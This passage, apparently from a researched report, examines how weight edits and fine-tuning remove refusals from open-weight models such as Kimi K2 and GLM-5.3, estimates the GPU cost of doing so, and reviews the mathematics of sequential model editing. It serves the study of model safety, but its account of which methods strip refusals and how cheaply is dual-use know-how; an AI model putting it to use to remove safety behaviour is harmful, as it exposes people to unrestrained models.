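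This plausibly explains why refusals might survive a crude intervention, and it's a better argument than one based on the number of parameters alone. But one person's quick attempt can't show whether the behaviour has many sources or the chosen method happened to miss it. The experimenter also gave no figure for refusals to compare with the 7 percent, and got K2.5 to answer harmful requests by other means.

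### What happened to Kimi K2

Hadetskyi and colleagues did change the original K2. On their own test requests, its refusal rate for cybersecurity fell from 100 percent to 7 percent. The edited model still refused all requests for explicit content, 88 percent of those for misinformation and 44 percent of those that involved violating someone's privacy. So a weight edit can change a trillion-parameter model's safety behaviour, and can do so more in one area than in others.

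The effect was much smaller on a second set of requests, taken from public benchmarks, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88 to 51 percent. The researchers found that the less a request resembled the examples used to calculate the edit, the less readily an edited model complied. Their own test requests were probably closer to those examples than the public ones were. Someone arguing that large models resist modification could fairly cite the 51 percent, because an edit that works mainly on requests like those its maker had in mind leaves much of the behaviour in place.

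The team counted a reply as a refusal only if it matched one of 31 patterns, such as "I cannot", so a vague or evasive reply could be counted as compliance. For most subjects outside cybersecurity, the team used only 32 of its own requests, and for explicit content only 16, so small differences between subjects are unreliable.

Across all 24 models, the same kind of edit had a modest effect on the public benchmarks, reducing refusals about cybercrime by an average of 15.5 percentage points. Although the team was targeting cybersecurity, refusals about misinformation fell further, by 22.3 points, and refusals about copyright rose in some models.

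Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. The researchers sorted the models into three tiers by their biggest fall in refusals, with twelve in the most susceptible tier, seven in the middle and five that they call resistant. Mistral-Large, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, didn't change at all. K2's refusals fell by 22.8 points overall, which put it in the most susceptible tier. However, the comparison favoured K2, because the team developed its approach on that model and then applied a fixed version to every model. A team that had started with Mistral-Large might have produced a different ranking.

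### Size, architecture or safety training

If size protected models, the largest ones should be in the resistant tier. The inventory that Hadetskyi and colleagues provide gives these counts:

| Total parameters | Most susceptible | Partly susceptible | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 billion | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 99 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 billion or more | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The table gives the resistance argument some support, since small models are mostly in the first column and large ones mostly are not. But the two large models in that column, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and K2 (about a trillion), are the biggest in the study. All five resistant models have between about 15 and 235 billion parameters, so resistance did not keep increasing with size up to a trillion.

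Comparisons between models from the same developer are also mixed. Meta's three smallest models were in the most susceptible tier and its three largest were not, as one would expect if size helped models resist modification. But refusals fell by 38.9 points in Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and by only 1.4 points in the 14-billion-parameter version. A difference that large between two similar models is hard to attribute to size.

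Hadetskyi and colleagues name safety training and architecture as the best predictors of resistance. They suggest that mixture-of-experts models are more resistant on average because they spread a richer set of concepts across their experts. Their own classification gives this little support. Four of the nine mixture-of-experts models were in the most susceptible tier, compared with eight of the fifteen dense ones, and the shares classed as resistant were almost the same (two of nine and three of fifteen). The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the two groups overlap substantially. These counts don't establish that architecture has an effect, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

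The method of safety training looks like a more promising explanation. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Refusals typically fell by about 30 points in models trained mainly this way. They usually fell by only 5 to 8 points in the Qwen3 models, which the study lists under a form of reinforcement learning that scores several of the model's answers to the same question against each other. Possibly, teaching a model a simple distinction between good and bad answers might leave a simple, easily removed trace in the weights, while another method might tie refusals to more of what the model does.

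In this study, the type of safety training nearly coincides with the developer. Every model with the second kind of training comes from Alibaba, and Mistral hasn't disclosed how it safety-trained its two fully resistant models. Developers also differ in their training data, network design and amount of post-training, any of which could explain the results. The 38.9-point fall in one Qwen3 model also shows that the apparent protection is unreliable even within a single family. A proper test would give copies of one pre-trained model different kinds of safety training, then try the same edit on each copy.

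### From resisting one method to resisting modification

Whether a model appears resistant depends heavily on the method used, as results for GPT-OSS-20B show. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing a single direction had almost no useful effect on the model's refusals. Marbut and colleagues used a different steering method and different test requests, and the model complied with 94 percent of the harmful requests when it had no system prompt.

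Similarly, simple steering had little effect on refusals in Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, but fine-tuning changed its safety behaviour for under $500. K2 is also less resistant than the partial success on public benchmarks suggests. Hadetskyi and colleagues mention versions altered by other people that refused at most 20 percent of requests on any subject tested.

The resistant tier has the same weakness. The study describes Zhipu's GLM-4.7 as fully resistant in one passage and partly susceptible in another. Kumari reports that Anthropic edited a successor, GLM-5.3, and removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals. The two models differ, so this doesn't prove that an edit would have worked on GLM-4.7, but it makes lasting resistance in that family look unlikely.

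Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do remove Mistral-Large's refusals, but across every subject at once. They add that a model may appear resistant because its refusals are robust, or because it doesn't represent different kinds of harm distinctly enough for an edit to separate them. In the second case, the resistance hinders a developer who wants to adjust the model's behaviour on one subject, but doesn't protect against someone who wants to remove all its refusals.

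## What the computing bill consists of

The cost of changing a model depends on how much each attempt costs and how many attempts it takes, since an edit that leaves the model's refusals intact on the first attempt may work on the tenth. The bill covers GPUs with enough memory to hold the model, the computing needed to run it, the calculation of the new weights, tests of the result, and pay for the people doing the work. A trillion-parameter model is a useful example because Kimi K2 and K2.5 are both about that size.

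### Holding the model in memory

Memory sets the minimum number of GPUs. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 H100s can only just hold the weights. Compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits each reduces the number of GPUs, and so does renting the H200, a later Nvidia GPU with 141 gigabytes.

| Bits per weight | 1 trillion parameters | H100s needed | H200s needed | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | H100s needed for K3 |
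|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 | 15 | 5.6 TB | 70 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 | 8 | 2.8 TB | 35 |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 7 | 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 |

These are minimums for the weights alone. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so anyone who needs 25 will probably rent 32. The model also needs working memory, mainly to cache what its attention steps computed for earlier tokens. Tom's Hardware suggests allowing about as much memory for GLM-5.3's cache as for its weights. That makes sense for long conversations, but short test questions need far less. Some newer designs also need less cache memory. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of K3's 93 layers keep a fixed-size record, however long the text, so the cache grows in only 24.

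The same arithmetic explains why FAR.AI's software was limited to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight H100s. The H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which can hold at most 320 billion weights at 16 bits. Compressing a larger model can make it fit, but it also makes the weights harder to edit directly. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so a small change may disappear when the software rounds the result to the nearest one.

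### Why an edit needs less memory than full training

Training every weight takes about eight times as much memory as holding the model at 16 bits. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way of dividing this memory among GPUs, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks it down:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how changing the weight would affect the error
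- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages kept by Adam, a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

*ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights fill only 3 gigabytes, but a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory couldn't train it using the standard software of the time. The four items above take up 24 gigabytes, and the intermediate results of each training step need more.

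For a trillion parameters, the total is 16 terabytes, which fills the memory of 200 H100s. The Kimi Team's figure for K2 is lower, at 6 terabytes, because it covers the weights and their gradients but not what the optimiser stores.

Adapter-based fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, avoids most of this memory use because the frozen original weights need no gradients or running averages. Training a billion added weights takes 16 gigabytes on top of the 2 terabytes for the frozen ones. The cost that the evaluation reported for fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 suggests a shortcut of this kind, because using 200 H100s for ten hours at $2 each per hour would cost $4,000, eight times as much.

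A direct edit needs no optimiser, and the engineer can calculate it one matrix at a time. Some methods use gradients to work out what a layer should produce, but they compute them for a few vectors rather than a trillion weights.

*Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) describes software that moves part of the load from GPU memory to a computer's ordinary memory or its disks. The experts in one layer of K2 take up about 34 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a single H100 could in principle process the model one layer at a time. This would be slow, because the weights would have to be loaded from disk repeatedly. Someone with less money can therefore use fewer GPUs and wait longer, up to a point.

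### Running the model and calculating the edit

For each token, the program multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. A model with N active parameters that processes T tokens therefore needs about

$$\text{operations} = 2NT$$

K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so processing 10 million tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 can sustain perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, so the job takes 27 minutes of arithmetic on one GPU. K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need almost an hour and a half. The 405-billion-parameter Llama takes less memory than K2, but because it is a dense model it needs about thirteen times as much computation, which would take more than five and a half hours.

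Counting operations in this way gives roughly accurate estimates for large jobs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used similar formulas to estimate the GPU time needed to train DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The formulas predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million.

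The estimate is less reliable for writing text, because a model writes one token at a time and its GPUs spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that a server with eight GPUs in DeepSeek's service read about 73,700 tokens a second or wrote 14,800, on average. At those speeds, 10 million tokens take 18 GPU-minutes to read and 90 to write. The formula gives 31 for either. Reading was faster than the formula predicts partly because the service had already processed and stored more than half of the input. DeepSeek's servers handled hundreds of conversations at once, and a small team with ordinary software would probably be slower. But even at a tenth of DeepSeek's writing speed, 10 million tokens would take only 15 GPU-hours.

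Research on factual edits shows most clearly how much computation it takes to calculate a change to the weights. MEMIT, a common method for editing many facts at once, first measures how a layer's internal vectors vary across ordinary text, so that the edit can avoid disturbing unrelated vectors. This step normally uses 44 million tokens. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) found that 32,000 tokens gave nearly identical results on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and reduced the time for this step to seconds. MEMIT needed more than 32,000 tokens when it edited only a few facts at a time.

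The researchers scaled the amount of text to the length of the vectors entering the edited matrix, so a model with more parameters doesn't necessarily need more text. A mixture-of-experts model probably does, because each token reaches only a few experts. Still, processing the full 44 million tokens would take K2 only about two GPU-hours of arithmetic.

### Trial runs, tests and idle GPUs

Anthropic's team used 2,200 GPU-hours on GLM-5.3. At DeepSeek's generation speed, that would produce almost 15 billion tokens, far more than one edit and one round of tests could plausibly need, so most of the GPU-hours must have gone to something else.

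Suppose the engineers at the hospital that wants its model to stop recommending doses write 2,000 test questions, and the model produces 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each. One round of tests takes about 0.9 GPU-hours at DeepSeek's speed. Testing 50 versions of the edit therefore takes about 45 GPU-hours, many times more than calculating any one version. The engineers also have to keep the model loaded while they write code, read answers and track down mistakes. If they rent 16 H100s for five eight-hour days, they pay for 640 GPU-hours, and the GPUs are idle for more than 90% of that time.

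These numbers are invented, but they show how a project can use hundreds of GPU-hours when the calculation itself takes minutes. The published accounts are consistent with this. According to Vonk, Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, so nearly three-quarters of the 2,200 apparently went on learning how to do the job. But the press accounts give only the total, so the split between failed attempts, tests and idle hardware is unknown.

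Trial and error adds to the time, as *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) shows on a smaller scale. It edited 1,000 facts and then looked for a short prefix that, placed before a question, would make the model give its original answer again. Editing the facts and training a prefix of numerical vectors took less than two hours on one H200. Finding a prefix of ordinary tokens took between 1.4 and 6.3 hours, because the search ran the model on 256 candidates at every step.

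Eight GPUs would take about 3 days to complete 600 GPU-hours of work and 11.5 days to complete 2,200. Eight H200s could hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, but eight H100s could not. Adding GPUs would shorten the work only while they had something to compute. If somebody has to read the results of each trial before the next can start, extra GPUs mostly add idle time.

Labour adds $8,000 to this, for two working weeks at $100 an hour. An experienced team spends less on both labour and computing because it makes fewer false starts and so needs the GPUs for less time.

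The computing bill rises gradually with model size. K3 takes about 2.8 times as much memory as K2 and a little over three times as much arithmetic per token, so the same series of trials should cost roughly three times as much. The number of trials is harder to predict. If refusals are spread more widely in larger models, as Cracken AI's researchers found in many newer models, finding an edit that works could take more attempts.

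### Compared with training the model

DeepSeek-V3 is close in size to GLM-5.3, at least if GLM-5.3 has the larger of its two reported parameter counts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of each phase of training at $2 per GPU-hour:

| Phase | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
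| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours are less than a thousandth of the total for training DeepSeek-V3. That total excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs. Other models took even more GPU-hours to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, about eleven times as many as for DeepSeek-V3.

But an edit keeps nearly everything that pre-training produced, so post-training is the fairer comparison. Anthropic's team used 44 percent of the 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for all of V3's post-training, and safety was only one part of that post-training. On these figures, removing refusals takes very little computing compared with building the model, but may not take much less than training them in. The comparison is rough because it involves two different models, and developers now often do much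 more reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did in 2024. DeepSeek's figure also probably excludes the computing for the separate reasoning model it used to teach V3.

### Rental prices in October 2026

Anthropic's $4,400 figure is based on a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which was low for autumn 2026. In mid-October, the going rate for completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large or well-known providers charged more. The GPU rental company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon's cloud service listed prepaid blocks of eight H100s at $5.97 per GPU-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

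| Price basis | Per H100-hour | 600 GPU-hours | 2,200 GPU-hours | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate | $2.00 | $1,200 | $4,400 | Vonk |
| Completed rentals | $2.74 | $1,640 | $6,030 | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised price | $3.53 | $2,120 | $7,770 | EconoTimes |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $2,700 | $9,900 | Asianet Newsable |
| Amazon, prepaid block | $5.97 | $3,580 | $13,130 | IntuitionLabs |

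GPU rents rose in 2026 even as the chips aged, making modification more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rate on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Over 2026, H100 rents rose 35 percent and H200 rents 160 percent, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. SemiAnalysis also found that on-demand GPUs had sold out, so a small buyer might have had more trouble finding 16 linked GPUs than paying for them.

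A GPU with a higher hourly price can be a cheaper way to hold a large model. Nebius charges $5.40 an hour for an H200, 20 percent more than for an H100, but an H200 has 76 percent more memory. Eight H200s can hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits for about $43 an hour. Holding the same model takes at least 13 H100s, which cost more than $58 an hour.

### First attempts, repeats, copies and later use

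A team pays every part of the bill on its first attempt. At mid-October prices, the 2,200 GPU-hours cost between $6,000 and $7,800, and the team's pay could easily double that. A team that has done the work before and is editing the developer's next version might need 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,600 to $2,100, and correspondingly less labour.

Someone who downloads an altered copy needs only time and storage. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit connection and fits on an ordinary disk.

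Using the model is a separate expense and can soon cost more than the edit. Eight H100s cost $28 an hour at the median advertised price, or about $20,000 a month if run continuously.

If those eight could generate text as fast as DeepSeek's servers, 100 million tokens would cost about $53, compared with the single-stream estimate of $8,422 from Tom's Hardware. Zhipu's price for GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, was $4.40 per million output tokens, or $440 for 100 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*. The cost for a lone user with one conversation at a time would be closer to $8,422, while a group running hundreds of tasks at once could approach $53.

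## Whether repeated edits add up or break the model

Anyone who wants a single change can discard a failed edit and start again from the original weights, but a developer who maintains one model for years may find that harder. In sequential editing, the developer makes each change on top of the last. For example, the hospital might correct an outdated opening time in March, a superseded guideline in April and an overcautious refusal in May. Researchers have studied sequential editing mainly with facts, because they can easily check whether a model now names a different city. The arithmetic is the same whatever behaviour the weights produce, so it also helps explain when changes to safety behaviour might interfere with each other.

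### A weight matrix as a store of facts

A feed-forward step first expands a token's vector and suppresses some of the result. It then multiplies what remains by an output matrix, W, and adds the product to the token's vector. Researchers call the input to W a key, k, and its output a value, v, so that v = Wk. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give the example of "the latest Olympic Game was held in Paris". The key encodes the subject and the relation ("the latest Olympic Game", "was held in"), and the value encodes "Paris". To change the fact, an engineer has to make W return a different value for that key.

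An ordinary lookup table keeps each entry in its own row, so changing one leaves the others alone. A matrix stores all its facts in the same numbers. If the engineer adds a change Δ to W, the new matrix returns the desired value when

$$(W + \Delta)k = v, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \Delta k = v - Wk$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the value W returns now. Many choices of Δ close this gap. The smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives the simplest edit:

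$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{T}}{k^{T}k}$$

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row instead of a column, and kᵀk is a single number, the sum of the key's squared entries. Multiplying W' by k cancels kᵀk and leaves Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For any other key x, the output shifts by

$$\frac{(v - Wk)\,(k^{T}x)}{k^{T}k}$$

The number kᵀx measures how much the two keys overlap. It is zero when they are at right angles and grows as they become more alike, so an edit affects other facts in proportion to how similar their keys are to the edited fact's key.

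### Two edits that collide

The leak shows up even in a matrix with four entries. Start with the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and make edit A, which maps (1, 0) to (1, 1). The matrix currently returns (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1), and the formula gives

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Edit B should map (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.4). The matrix now returns (0.8, 1.4) for that key, so the gap is (0, −1). Since the key has length 1, the formula simply subtracts 0.8 and 0.6 from the bottom row:

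$$W_{AB} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Edit B works perfectly, so someone who tested only that edit would find nothing wrong. But (1, 0) now returns (1, 0.2) instead of (1, 1), so four-fifths of edit A has gone. That fraction is the overlap between the two keys, 0.8.

An engineer can protect edit A by confining edit B to changes that leave (1, 0) alone. Only the left column of the matrix affects that key, so the engineer changes only the right one. The bottom row has to turn (0.8, 0.6) into 0.4, and its left entry stays at 1, so its right entry must be (0.4 − 0.8)/0.6, or about −0.67:

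$$W_{\text{protected}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both edits now hold, but protection increases the size of edit B from 1 to 1.67. The extra change affects unprotected keys. For example, the key (0, 1) originally returned (0, 1). It returns (0, 0.4) after the unprotected edit and (0, −0.67) after the protected one.

Protecting a key also requires a larger change when the keys are more alike. The keys in this example are 37 degrees apart. If they were only 5 degrees apart, closing the same gap would take a change of about 11.5. The number of keys that can be protected is also limited. Two independent keys use up every direction in a two-column matrix, so any later edit would change the output for at least one of them. Real keys have thousands of entries, so the limit is much higher.

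### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022. They disturbed a model's internal vectors and looked for where undoing the disturbance restored the right answer. A few feed-forward steps in the middle layers mattered most for recalling a fact, so ROME edits the output matrix of one of them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write ROME's update as the simplest edit above. The original version also replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both the numerator and the denominator, where C records how strongly the keys from ordinary text use each direction. This shifts the change towards directions that few other keys use.

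MEMIT, which followed in 2023, spreads its changes over several layers. It stacks the new facts' keys as the columns of a matrix K₁ and their desired values as the columns of V₁. The gaps are then R = V₁ − WK₁. Another matrix, K₀, holds the keys of facts that the edit should preserve. MEMIT looks for the Δ that minimises

$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - R \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries. The left-hand term is the error on the new facts, and the other is the disturbance to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

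$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(K_0K_0^{T} + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

With edit A's key in K₀, this formula produces exactly the protected version of edit B. In a real model an exact answer is usually out of reach. Fang and colleagues say that researchers typically build K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, far more than a key has entries, so the preserved facts use almost every direction and MEMIT has to compromise. (Suresh and Hariharan leave K₀ out of their version of MEMIT, and their statement that it has no explicit protection for old facts appears to be a mistake.)

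AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a near-ban. It splits K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that measures how heavily the preserved keys use it. Fang and colleagues keep the directions with eigenvalues no higher than 0.01, put them in the columns of a matrix Û, and calculate P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a change by P removes every part of it that lies outside those little-used directions. In the small example, P would keep the right column and delete the left. Where K_p holds the keys of all earlier edits and I is an identity matrix, the update is

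$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1}$$

The I term comes from a penalty on large changes. This penalty keeps edits from growing without limit, but it may make an edit fall slightly short of its target.

Fang and colleagues prove that such an update leaves the preserved facts unchanged, but the proof covers only the facts sampled for K₀. Earlier edits are less protected, because K_p enters the calculation as a penalty that new edits can outweigh. All the edits must also share the same little-used directions, which AlphaEdit computes once at the start. AlphaEdit will therefore probably hold up well for some time and then deteriorate.

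### Results after thousands of edits

In the original 2024 experiments, Fang and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT and ROME by making 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in batches of 100. They used CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, and counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. AlphaEdit succeeded 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT and 64.4 percent for ROME. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary questions, the figures were 94.5, 34.6 and 2.0 percent. Even with AlphaEdit, the score for leaving closely related facts unchanged fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent.

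Preferring one answer to another is an easy test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, asked whether edited models would give the new answer in normal use. Across six methods, single edits to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, while earlier research had reported about 96 percent. The team then made the usual test more realistic one step at a time. These are ROME's results for single edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

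| Test conditions, each added to those above | Success |
|---|---|
| Usual test: the question alone, with the correct earlier words of the answer supplied | 98.5% |
| Task instructions come before the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| Another language model judges the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3% |
| The model decides for itself when to stop | 55.6% |

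Scores drop most when the model is allowed to finish its answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One answered "April 1st" and then wrote that the day ended at noon on April 2nd. Refusal tests normally let a model write its own reply, so they avoid the worst of this problem.

Yang and colleagues next made 1,000 edits, one after another, to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and then ran the realistic test. Average success across the methods was about 9 percent, and most of that came from a restricted form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5 percent. ROME and MEMIT reached at most 0.2 percent. On average, the edited models kept their answers to only about 21 percent of unrelated questions, and GRACE raised that average heavily. GRACE stores its edits outside the original weights, so it preserved all the unrelated answers,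 but it taught the models almost nothing.

In a smaller experiment, the team used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits. The first batch worked well until later ones overwrote it, and each new batch was less effective than the one before. Edit A was overwritten in the same way, but here the damage from earlier edits also made the model harder to edit. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, although no method in that comparison reached 30 percent. A developer who keeps a list of corrections could therefore do better by reapplying the whole list to the original weights than by adding each correction to an already edited model.

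Suresh and Hariharan tested AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues had not, on the three models it was first tested on and five newer ones with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. They reproduced its main scores after 2,000 edits. Two measures of text quality were much lower than Fang and colleagues had reported, but they were also lower for the unedited models, so the two teams may have measured them differently. AlphaEdit worked less consistently on the newer models, which Suresh and Hariharan attribute to differences in architecture. Phi-3, for example, merges matrices that AlphaEdit was designed to find separately.

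In a run extended to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. A likely reason is that all the edits share a fixed set of free directions, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Long runs of factual edits worsened the models' general abilities and also their refusal behaviour, which was tested with XSTest, a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. For a developer, this is the most worrying result in the literature on repeated edits, because none of the edits concerned safety and a team correcting facts might not think to test refusals.

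Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, report far longer sequences. For each edit, their method records two things at a chosen layer: the internal vector at the position of the answer, and the gradient, which shows how that layer's output should change. It joins them into one long vector z and rescales it using a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of everything recorded so far:

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

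where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method then calculates the change to the weights in one step:

$$\Delta = (H^{T}H + I)^{-1}H^{T}V$$

The rows of H are the recorded vectors, and the rows of V are the changes the edits require, calculated from the rescaled gradients. The formula is close to MEMIT's, but it uses rows instead of columns and has the identity matrix I in place of the preserved facts. Gu and colleagues argue that rescaling makes the two formulas nearly equivalent, because it evens out how heavily old knowledge uses each direction.

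UltraEdit's success rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 90 percent after 20,000 ZsRE edits and 88 percent after 100,000. After 20,000 edits, AlphaEdit's success rate had fallen to 74 percent on the same model, 50 percent on GPT-J and zero on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Gu and colleagues also built a larger set of questions and used it to make 2 million edits with UltraEdit to each of four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The success rate was still 81 to 83 percent. Shorter runs on models with 14 and 27 billion parameters also went well.

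When the researchers stopped updating the running averages, average success after 20,000 edits fell from 84.5 to 1.1 percent. Each batch of edits changes the vectors that the next batch works with, so measurements from the original model soon go out of date. A safety edit calculated from the original weights would presumably also be out of date if it were added to a heavily edited copy.

Two million edits did less harm than expected from earlier results, but Gu and colleagues tested general abilities only after 20,000 edits, when the model did about as well as the original on four standard tests. For the longest run, the main evidence that nothing else changed is that Llama 3 answered 78 percent of "unrelated" questions correctly. The unedited model answered only 27 percent correctly on questions from the same set. The edits must have taught the model something that carried over to these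 questions, perhaps the expected form of a short answer, so the score can't show that they left everything else unchanged.

| Test | Parameters | Sequential edits | Edits that worked at the end | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, AlphaEdit | 8 billion | 2,000 | 98.9% (easy test) | Related facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, six older methods | 7 to 8 billion | 1,000 | About 9% on average | About 21% of unrelated answers survived |
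| Suresh and Hariharan, AlphaEdit | 1 to 8 billion | Up to 10,000 | Stable to 3,000, worse after about 5,000 | General ability and refusal behaviour got worse |
| Gu and colleagues, UltraEdit | 8 billion | 20,000 | 90% | Close to the original on four tests |
| Gu and colleagues, UltraEdit | 6 to 8 billion | 2 million | 81% to 83% | General tests not run |

The success rates come from different tests, so only the broad pattern can be compared. The older methods failed within a thousand edits, while newer ones keep working for thousands or possibly millions. Whether a model still works after repeated editing depends at least as much on the method as on the number of edits.

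### Language models as editors

In November 2026, several groups published experiments in which a language model chose the edits itself. It received a goal in plain words, read the weights, did calculations on them and wrote new values. Unlike a fixed formula, this kind of editor can detect that an earlier change did harm and adjust.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set five language models 42 tasks of this kind, on networks ranging from 2,000 parameters to 7 billion. They score each attempt as

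$$S = G \cdot e^{-2.23D} \cdot (1 - 0.1u) \cdot (1 - 0.1c)$$

G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. D is the drop on general tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and u and c are the shares of the permitted edit size and computing that the attempt used. With the constant 2.23, a D of 0.1 lowers the score by a fifth. An edit that achieves 80 percent of the possible improvement, causes a drop of 0.1 and uses half of each allowance scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.58. Because the factors multiply, an edit that achieves no improvement scores zero regardless of D, u and c.

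Each task in the benchmark by Marasini and colleagues starts from fresh weights, so it measures how well a model makes one edit and gives little evidence about a series of edits. On the 13 repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.57 on the nine it attempted. Both did much better at writing small networks from scratch, scoring 0.83 and 0.86 respectively. One repair task is to make a model less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user says, but most have little to do with safety. When the Claude models had to tell a difficult edit from an impossible one, they scored about 0.49, roughly the score expected from guessing. All these figures are lower bounds, because any run flagged by the benchmark's rule-checker scores zero until a person has reviewed it.

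In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report some direct evidence on combining edits. They had GPT-6 Astra repair two small Qwen3.5 models that read images, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Both models often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Each editor was allowed 40 forward passes, but in this study a single pass can cover 512 practice questions, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens each. Forty passes can therefore produce up to 335 million tokens, which would take about 50 GPU-hours at the speed DeepSeek reports for its much larger model.

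Several editors worked independently, and an automatic check on 1,000 questions none of them had seen was used to choose which edit to keep. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the best result came from combining the edits of two editors that had changed different matrices. On the smaller model, a published edit by other researchers raised average accuracy on six image tests from 48.2 to 55.0 percent, and adding Keel's repair raised it another 1.1 points. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues applied Keel again to a model it had already repaired and gained a little more by changing only six numbers.

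So edits can add up, at least in pairs. Edits to different matrices can't overwrite each other's weights, although a change in an early layer still alters the keys that reach later ones. Testing every combination before keeping it probably mattered as much as editing separate matrices, because one editing session could produce a good repair and the next could produce none.

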